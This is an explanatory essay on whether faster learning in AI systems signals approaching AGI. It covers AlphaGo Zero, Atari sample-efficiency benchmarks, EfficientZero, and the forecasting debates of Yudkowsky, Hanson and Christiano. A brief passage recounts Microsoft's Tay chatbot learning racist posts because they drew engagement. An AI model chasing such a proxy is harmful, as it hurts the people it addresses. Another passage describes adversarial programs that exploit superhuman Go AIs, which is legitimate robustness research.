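# Faster Learning as an Early Sign of Artificial General Intelligence

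## What learning speed means and when a sign counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Some forecasters expect a speedup to signal AGI in advance, with systems mastering new tasks from far less experience, or each generation of systems outdoing the last by a wider margin or after a shorter wait. Others answer that AI has had such spurts before, and that a spurt doesn't show how far off AGI is. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from a handful of episodes between 2017 and 2026. Interpreting them requires specifying which kind of speed is meant and how much such a sign could prove even in the best case.

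An answer is most useful before AGI arrives, because preparation is slow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, and that testers have to look for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model. They also note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, in which case much of that work would finish too late. Forecasts are also changing quickly. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2022, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. Such a large shift suggests that researchers were reacting to something they had just seen, and it would be good to know whether it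 deserved that much weight.

### Two kinds of speed

Learning speed is how quickly a single system gets good at a task. It can change independently of the pace of gains, which is how quickly the best available systems improve from one release to the next. Suppose a laboratory trains a translation program on a billion sentences this year, ten billion next year and a hundred billion the year after. Its translations may improve faster and faster even though the program learns no more from each sentence than it did at the start. If a rival's method then needs only ten million sentences to match the first year's results, learning speed has risen a hundredfold, but the best translation on the market is no better than before.

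Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the output improves. A language model trains mainly on text, learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, the system acts and sometimes receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. This doesn't require text to imitate. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model gets better at a task because the prompt, the material a user supplies, contains examples or instructions.

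Researchers usually track the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark saturates when the leading models score so high that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

Whether a system learns fast can also depend on whether speed is measured by time, data or computation. Sample efficiency is the performance a system reaches for a given amount of data or experience. A program that plays thousands of matches at once may master a game in an afternoon, but its sample efficiency is very low if it needed more matches than a person could play in several lifetimes.

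### What AGI would be

Whether fast learning is a sign of AGI depends on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts existing definitions into five families by what each one measures. The loosest is based on performance, so a system qualifies if it beats people at many cognitive tasks. Another is based on economic substitution, as in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as one level on that scale, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

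The remaining families of definitions are based on psychology or on learning itself. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

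These families of definitions can give different results for the same system. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and found support for it only under the performance family. The result under the economic family was inconclusive because evidence about replaced labour was lacking, and the claim was not confirmed under the other three. One author did all the scoring, so the grades are open to dispute, but the mismatch between definitions hardly depends on them.

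If general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, then fast learning is part of AGI and cannot be an early sign of it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take this definition furthest in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They would drop the word "general" and judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that a list of tasks a system must perform never ends, whereas speed of adaptation can be measured. However, they leave open how to decide which tasks matter, and a speed measured on the wrong tasks would be of little use.

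If AGI is defined by the work a system can do, the link between learning speed and AGI is weaker. A system could learn most paid work slowly, from enormous amounts of data, and still meet OpenAI's definition, because its makers need to train it only once and can then copy it. A very quick learner could fail to meet the same definition if nobody gave it the tools or training to do the work. Fast learning is still indirect evidence of AGI in this sense, because jobs change and much of what people do at work leaves few records to train on.

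Some definitions account for learning only partly or indirectly. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use include long-term memory storage, a weak point of the models they examined, so a system that cannot retain what it is told will score badly. (Their "speed" category covers reaction times and fluency on simple tasks, not learning.) Genewein and colleagues draw on a theoretical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They add that learning systems should be compared over a whole lifetime of experience. A slow learner loses points on such a score for as long as it is still learning, so the score depends on learning speed even though the definition doesn't mention it.

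### How far a sign should move a belief

A precursor signal is an observation, made before AGI arrives, that should raise the probability that AGI is near. By how much depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if AGI is near) ÷ P(sign, if AGI is not near)

The odds that AGI is near after seeing a sign equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the sign's probability if AGI is near to its probability if it is not. A forecaster who puts 20% on AGI within five years can treat that belief as 1,000 possible futures, 200 of which have AGI by then. A sign with a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is not would appear in 180 of those 200 futures and 480 of the other 800. AGI is near in 180 of the 660 futures with the sign, so seeing it raises the forecast to about 27%. If the 0.6 were 0.1 instead, the sign would appear in only 80 of the 800, and the forecast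 would rise to 180 out of 260, or about 69%. Both signs are equally likely when AGI is near, so the second is stronger evidence only because it appears less often when AGI is not near.

The absence of the weaker sign is more informative. The sign is missing from 20 of the near futures and 320 of the far ones, so a forecaster who looks for it and does not find it should lower their probability of a near future from 20% to about 6%.

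AGI has never arrived, so nobody can look up how likely a given sign is when AGI is near. But we can ask how the sign might appear when AGI is not near. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Some people had thought that a computer could become world champion only through progress towards AGI, but the win mostly showed that chess could be played at that level without techniques that carry over to other problems. Yudkowsky sees this as a selection effect, in which the first impressive feats that computers achieve will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. People could make a similar mistake when AI systems saturate one benchmark after another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls such a run "somewhat misleading" as evidence of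 acceleration, because nobody knows how hard the tests are relative to one another.

An apparent sign of faster learning can also reflect the resources people put in. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth behind recent AI to three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", with wide uncertainty on each factor. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost two-fifths of that growth. If budgets stayed flat, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, but gains would slow considerably even though no system had become worse at learning. Only the algorithmic factor resembles learning speed, since it tracks how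 much computation is needed to reach a given result.

Inputs have some value as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computation and capital investment among the most robust signals available, but add that computation is necessary, not sufficient, for capability. A forecaster goes wrong by counting the same money twice, once as investment and again as progress. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 20% belief to about 56%. If all four reflect the same growth in spending, they are closer to one sign, and the belief should rise only to about 27%.

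A sign can also be valid but come too late. Genewein and colleagues observe that some forces speed research up while others slow it down, and that the difference between the two growth rates is hard to measure reliably early on. By the time the data are clear, it may be too late for a useful warning. The signs that provide the strongest evidence therefore probably also leave the least time to respond.

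### Fire alarms and canaries

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there will be signs AGI is coming, but none that will work like a fire alarm. His essay opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. On Yudkowsky's reading, the students in groups had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. In the terms used above, an alarm can have a poor likelihood ratio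 and still get people to leave.

Yudkowsky supported this with historical examples. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky wrote that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is decades or months away. He imagined a flood of papers solving deep problems "at an increasing pace", and expected that some sceptics would then guess fifteen years while others kept protesting. After each advance, nobody would know how many more were needed. He called that scenario implausibly specific, and also took seriously another in which outsiders see almost nothing until a secret project succeeds.

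The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that experts may say "decades" when an advance is near, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often experts say it when the advance really is decades off, and Yudkowsky grants that people said it then too. Two anecdotes about private hunches also don't show that careful measurement would have failed to detect that the advance was near. His claim about agreement has held up better. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have since passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks built to last, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, but they do want triggers for reopening a forecast, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

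In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose choosing the warning signs in advance. The name comes from the birds that coal miners kept to detect bad air. Experts first list the milestones between present systems and some event of concern, then draw arrows to show which milestones depend on which. A canary is a milestone that many others depend on, or a bottleneck that blocks the way to an important one. Their examples of possible canaries include better data efficiency in deep learning, which means faster learning.

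Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", a system that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows between them themselves, and they call the result far from definitive. It yielded three candidate signs: abstract representations that keep the separate features of an input apart, the ability to reason about things one cannot see (such as number or intention), and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the closest to learning speed, because they expect it to let systems keep learning as new information comes in.

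A milestone on which much else depends is very likely to appear before AGI, but the map allows it to appear thirty years before. So a canary of this sort may resemble the weaker sign in the example, in that its absence is stronger evidence than its arrival. Cremer and Whittlestone also favour a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because they would rather watch some false positives than miss a real warning. That is a reasonable precaution, but it lowers the likelihood ratio.

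The deeper disagreement is over whether anyone can draw the arrows on such a map. Yudkowsky thought that people were unlikely to know which pieces were missing, or how hard they were to get, until they had them all. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the estimates will be uncertain and sometimes wrong. They reply that researchers already rely on private maps of this kind whenever they choose a project, and that others can correct a map once it is on paper.

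Researchers can say beforehand what would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) collects such answers from interviews, in which coding ability came up most often. One participant gave the example of a system that writes 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. Genewein and colleagues (2026) already cite a case in which people used AI to translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But translating a program is different from writing a new one, and some of the translated lines may have been wrong, so people could still disagree about whether even this concrete milestone has been met.

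## AlphaGo Zero: superhuman Go after three days of self-play

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, was an early case of fast learning that people took as a sign of what was to come. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, and a game can last 300 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

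According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from 160,000 of their games, then learned from 100 million or more games against itself. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, and within three days it was far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

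### How it learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning. Its parameters start out random, so the first games are random too.

The program does not simply play the move that the network rates highest. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which during training consists of 1,600 short explorations of how the game might continue. Each exploration starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing at every step the move with the highest total of

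Q + U, where U is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. U therefore favours moves with a high P and a low N, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move that led there. After the search, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.

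When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position in the game becomes a training example. Training pushes the network's move probabilities (p) towards the share of visits each move received in the search (π), and its value (v) towards the result (z), which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It does this by minimising

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so a network that learns to predict the search becomes stronger, and a stronger network then guides a better search. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, explained the effect in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026). Once the network can guess at a glance what a thousand steps of search would conclude, the next thousand steps begin from there.

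The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network predicted expert moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

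DeepMind next removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that it passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after two. In a thousand games against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy from scratch for each, so the shogi copy gained nothing from the chess copy's training.

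### Fast by the clock, slow by the game

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in only three days, but it played 4.9 million games against itself in that time. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life.

| AlphaGo Zero's result | Training time | Games against itself | Multiple of Lee's 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | about 2.5 million, at a steady rate | 50 |
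| Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 72 hours | 4.9 million | 98 |
| Beats AlphaGo Master 89–11 (larger network) | 40 days | 29 million | 580 |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing two games a day about 6,700 years. It managed this by playing many games in parallel. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so at 250 to 300 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken 16 to 19 years. On average, then, about 2,000 games must have been running at once.

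Counting games somewhat understates how much practice people get, because they also learn Go in other ways. One reader of an essay by Yudkowsky, discussed below, objected that serious players spend much of their time solving set problems and reviewing games together. But even if games made up only a tenth of Lee's practice, the total would be equivalent to 500,000 games, still about a tenth of what AlphaGo Zero played. Another reader compared the program with humanity as a whole, roughly estimating that people have played about five trillion games of Go, which would make AlphaGo Zero a million times more efficient. The comparison has some merit, since Lee inherited centuries of strategy that the program had to rediscover. However, most of those games were between amateurs and added nothing to what anyone knew.

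AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after about 2.5 million games, compared with the 100 million used to train that version, although it may have used more computation for each game. Its sample efficiency was much better than its predecessor's but still far below a person's. It also learned skills in a different order from people. Ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things beginners learn, came surprisingly late in its training.

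Hours are a poor measure of learning speed even when comparing one program with another. In an early version of the AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero took 8 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. The 2018 paper gives 30 hours, even though the program needed fewer than half as many training steps. AlphaZero also had 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating its games. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, described AlphaGo Zero's training run, at about 3 × 10²³ calculations, as a huge outlier for its time. Much of the apparent speed was therefore a matter of spending. Efficiency did improve later: by Jang's account, the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player to about a fortieth in 2020. (EfficientZero,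 a later relative of AlphaZero, tackled the shortage of experience directly, in Atari video games.)

### The argument over sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky had been debating the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about what they called "foom", a jump in one AI system's abilities over weeks or hours that would leave the rest of the world far behind. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many firms that shared tools and knowledge. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side because it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, and because it was a simple design from one laboratory. On Hanson's view, he argued, progress should have required many specialised parts from many suppliers.

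Yudkowsky also stressed the "sheer speed of capability gain". In two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being so strong that beating people was no longer interesting. His main argument for foom had relied on AI systems that improve their own design. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, so he concluded that something like foom could happen without self-improvement. He granted that the program was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but said that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

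The two years in this argument are how long researchers took to improve the program, while the three days are how long the program took to learn. DeepMind's researchers produced the two-year gain by redesigning the program several times. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains support Yudkowsky's view that a better design can replace a lot of accumulated knowledge. But the newer type of network came from research on image recognition, which fits Hanson's view that tools spread from one field to another.

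Hanson replied within days. He thought the question was how fast one system could grow relative to the rest of the world, over a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Hanson expected a broadly capable system to need complicated combinations of such tools, so one strong program built mainly on a single tool "can't offer much evidence one way or another".

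Hanson had made a related point about earlier Go programs on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A firm can transform one product with a single secret innovation, but a national economy combines the work of many firms and grows more steadily. Hanson thought a Go program was like a product, while AGI would be as broad as a national economy, so he didn't consider a sudden leap in Go unusual for software. As evidence that would change his mind, he asked for a dataset of software projects in which some type of AI stood out for gains that were both broad and sudden.

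Several readers replied that weak evidence is still evidence. One of them thought AlphaGo Zero slightly favoured Yudkowsky and that Hanson was treating it as no evidence at all. Hanson answered by analogy that a large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one is evidence that they are becoming rarer, and over the whole period the two may cancel out.

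To see how that could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool as striking as AlphaGo Zero appears in any given year with probability 0.3 if Yudkowsky is right and 0.2 if Hanson is. Seeing one multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 1.5, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. Three quiet years followed by AlphaGo Zero would leave the odds almost unchanged. The readers could therefore be right that the announcement favoured Yudkowsky, while Hanson could be right that the decade as a whole did not. The size of the update depends on how often such tools appear, though, and neither side had an estimate of that.

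They came closer to agreeing on what evidence would settle the matter. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be a reason to switch sides. Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence.

### What happened next

AlphaGo Zero's method was hard to apply outside games. Silver and colleagues wrote that it was best suited to games in which both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. The program had a perfect copy of the rules, which it used to simulate future positions and score finished games. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn said that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulated robot arm can learn basic physics,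 but learning to screw a cap onto a bottle takes practice with real bottles. Nobody can run 2,000 real surgical operations at once to speed up training.

Most work also lacks the clear winner that a game of Go has. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to engage people on Twitter. Tay learned to post racist insults because they drew engagement, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Hidden information turned out to be less of an obstacle, since programs that learned by playing against themselves were already beating professionals at poker.

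Later work also cast doubt on how well such programs had learned Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, these programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The most effective one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacking programs lost even to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

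The weakness was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) first tested versions of KataGo that had practised on positions from the attack. These never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised the attacker's win rate from zero to 92%. The researchers then put a defender through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, still won 81% of games against it at one superhuman setting. Switching to a different type of network did not help either, which left self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never reach positions that expose its mistakes.

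The attackers could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, which no ordinary opponent can do. Perhaps a human champion would also have exploitable habits under those conditions. But a novice can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation. Millions of games had made KataGo superhuman on average, yet it kept losing to new versions of the ring even after training on many examples.

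The most general systems of the following years were language models, which learn mainly from human writing. That counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. According to the review, computing power mattered more than Yudkowsky expected and improvements spread more easily between systems, but he was right to dismiss Cyc, a database of hand-written facts that Hanson thought promising. One reader of the review added that the most useful systems "lean extremely heavily on imitation of human experts", and that game-playing programs were the exception.

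Language models also provided some of the evidence that Hanson had agreed would matter. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the essay applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3. They too beat many specialised programs with a simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computation, and a larger version was substantially better. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a fairly good early sign that simple learning methods could replace hand-built expertise. Its three days of training were a much weaker sign that AGI was near, because a perfect simulator and thousands of chips would have made Go quick to learn even if AGI were far off.

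Developers later returned to reinforcement learning to train language models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In programming, for example, a developer can run tests on the model's code and reinforce whatever the model wrote when the code passes. This gives the model much less guidance than AlphaGo Zero had. AlphaGo Zero got a suggested improvement from its search at every move, while a language model may get a single result for an answer of 100,000 tokens, with no indication of which tokens mattered. AlphaGo's kind of search is hard to apply to language because it relies on trying the same few moves repeatedly, and a sentence can continue in so many ways that a search would hardly ever try the same continuation twice. Jang thinks some other form of looking ahead may still work.

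## Atari: how much play an algorithm needs to learn a game

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days because DeepMind could run about 2,000 games at once. Researchers have mostly used old video games to measure how much an algorithm learns from each hour of play. The Arcade Learning Environment is a software package that runs more than fifty games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and has to discover what each joystick movement does.

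In 2015, DeepMind trained a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on most of these games, with a separate copy for each. DQN learns to estimate how many points each possible move will eventually bring, and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Each copy trained on 200 million frames of its game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 925 hours of play, or 39 days without a break.

Researchers compare results across games with a human-normalised score:

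(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that a program that moves at random gets 0% and one that equals a professional games tester gets 100%. The tester had practised each game for only about two hours, so 100% is a modest standard. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), human world records average about 1,230 times the tester's level. A few games with very high scores can dominate a program's mean, so papers usually report the median as well.

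### From 200 million frames to two hours

For several years, the best Atari programs needed more and more play. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the most ambitious projects had gone from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or almost 48 years of play. Training time fell, however. DQN trained for nine and a half days, whereas MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. MuZero thus learned 19 times faster than DQN in terms of training time, although it needed 100 times as many frames.

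No robot could practise that much in the real world. In 2019, "Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari", the paper that introduced a program called SimPLe, therefore proposed a test called Atari 100k. It allows a program 100,000 steps of play on each of 26 games. Each step is one action and lasts four frames, so the program sees 400,000 frames of each game. That is 111 minutes of play, a five-hundredth of the play DQN had.

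Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* that the human testers had the same amount of practice as the program. This makes the comparison fair only in hours of play, because a person new to a game already knows what balls, ladders and enemies are, while the program starts with random parameters and must learn to see as well as to play.

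### Dorner's doubling times

Dorner measured how quickly sample efficiency had been improving. He defined it as 1 divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score, so an algorithm that needs half as much play is twice as efficient. Rerunning dozens of old algorithms would have taken too long, so he collected published training curves, which are graphs of score against amount of play, and read off how much play each algorithm needed to first reach a chosen score. On Atari, one target was DQN's median score over 57 games.

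He treated each publication as a measurement of the best efficiency known on that date, and fitted an exponential curve to these measurements. He included papers that set no record, so a long period without improvement lengthened the estimated doubling time.

On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. Dorner also looked at continuous control, in which a program moves the joints of a simulated body such as a two-legged walker. There, sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

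Part of the progress on Atari came from more play. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use as many frames as they liked, but only every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half the progress came from extra frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation.

Even a real gain in sample efficiency didn't always require a new idea. Researchers changed the settings of Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, so that it trained more often on each stored piece of experience. This raised its sample efficiency with little data more than tenfold, though one tuned version used 32 times as much computation per sample. The algorithm could have done this from the start, but its developers had been aiming for high final scores. So a field can appear to improve suddenly when researchers have only started optimizing a different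 measure.

Dorner warned against extrapolating his curves. Extending the one for the simulated walker implied that a program would learn to walk passably from a single frame within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Progress had also been uneven. On the full set of Atari games, the record for sample efficiency dated from 2018, and he found no improvement in 2020. Some of his figures are also approximate because the published graphs he took them from were too coarse to read exactly.

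### What EfficientZero added to MuZero

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does not need the rules of a game because it learns a model of the game as it plays. One network turns the screen into a "state", a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next state. MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's, but inside this learned model.

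The quality of the search depends on the model, and MuZero's model has little to learn from. It trains on rewards, estimates of future reward and the results of earlier searches, which amount to a few numbers per step. In many games, most steps bring no reward. Billions of frames can make up for that, but 100,000 steps are too few, and MuZero's median score on Atari 100k was only 23%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which modifies MuZero in three ways. The most important is that, after each action, EfficientZero turns the real next screen into a state and trains the model to predict that state. Every step then provides hundreds of numbers to learn from, even if the score does not change.

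EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps, rather than the reward at each step. Predicting that a ball will soon slip past a paddle is easier than predicting the exact frame in which it will.

The remaining change deals with stale experience. A program with so little data has to reuse records from when it played badly, and the points it won then understate what it could win now. EfficientZero estimates the value of a recorded position as

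z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ₋₁ + γˡν

The u terms are the recorded rewards over the next l steps, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight, and ν is the value that a new search assigns to the position reached after those steps. The program uses a smaller l for older records, so it relies less on how it used to play.

With all three changes, EfficientZero's mean score was 194% and its median 109%. (These were 190% and 116% in an earlier version of the paper.) The median fell to 84% without the correction for stale experience, to 55% without the looser reward prediction, and to 34% without the training on future states. DQN reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same 26 games, with 500 times as much play.

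EfficientZero beat the human tester on 14 of the 26 games, and the results were very uneven. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it scored 414 points to the tester's 30. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 97 to the tester's 69,571.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether the jump was a surprise

EfficientZero became a test case in a November 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in AI because he thought that when many people work on a valuable problem, they find improvements steadily and leave little room for one group to leap ahead. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero might falsify this view. He considered MuZero part of the most AGI-like line of research, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, yet a few additions seemed to have enormously reduced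 the experience it needed.

It was unclear how much less play EfficientZero needed than earlier programs. Its budget was 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, while MuZero had used 200 million frames but reached higher scores. Yudkowsky first counted EfficientZero's 100,000 steps as frames, which would allow a gain of up to 2,000-fold. Comparing scores at 100,000 steps didn't give the size of the gain either, because nobody knows how much harder it is to go from 42% to 109% than from 14% to 42%. Yudkowsky argued that the useful number was how much more play the previous best program would need to catch up, which nobody had measured. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated a gain of about fourfold over the more data-efficient version of MuZero by extending a line on a published graph. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the runs needed to measure it would have taken too much time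 and computation.

Christiano found a fourfold gain believable, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method of the year before, and that method perhaps four times as efficient as its own predecessor, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He added that the field was small. The previous record holder on Atari 100k was SPR, which Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues had built in a much smaller academic group than DeepMind's. SPR already learned to predict its own future states. EfficientZero combined that idea with MuZero's search, which academics had mostly avoided because it was hard to implement. Christiano thought an expert asked beforehand would have expected the combination to work.

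He also denied that the result should greatly change expectations about transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In his view, learning an Atari game in two hours is largely a matter of learning to see, has little economic value, and has little in common with how people learn such games.

Dorner's measurements offer a check on Christiano's figures.

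| Basis | Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner, Atari | 10–18 months | 1.6x–2.3x | 4x–12x |
| Dorner, control from images | 4–9 months | 2.5x–8x | 16x–512x |
| Christiano's 4x, 2x and 4x | about 7 months | 2x–4x | 32x |

A 32-fold gain over three years is well above what Dorner's Atari rates imply. If Christiano's guesses were right, low-data Atari research had already been progressing unusually fast, and EfficientZero continued that trend. His figures do fit Dorner's range for control from images, another young area in which many researchers were deliberately aiming for sample efficiency. The tuning of Rainbow shows how large the early gains can be when a goal becomes popular. The comparison is inexact because Christiano was guessing and Dorner's Atari series uses more games and far more play.

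Yudkowsky accepted that neglect could explain the jump but thought this supported his view. He argued that if a large gain was possible because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, the line of research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected shortly before it succeeds. Christiano agreed that his own view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and he considered learning Atari from little data even more neglected than language modelling was in 2016.

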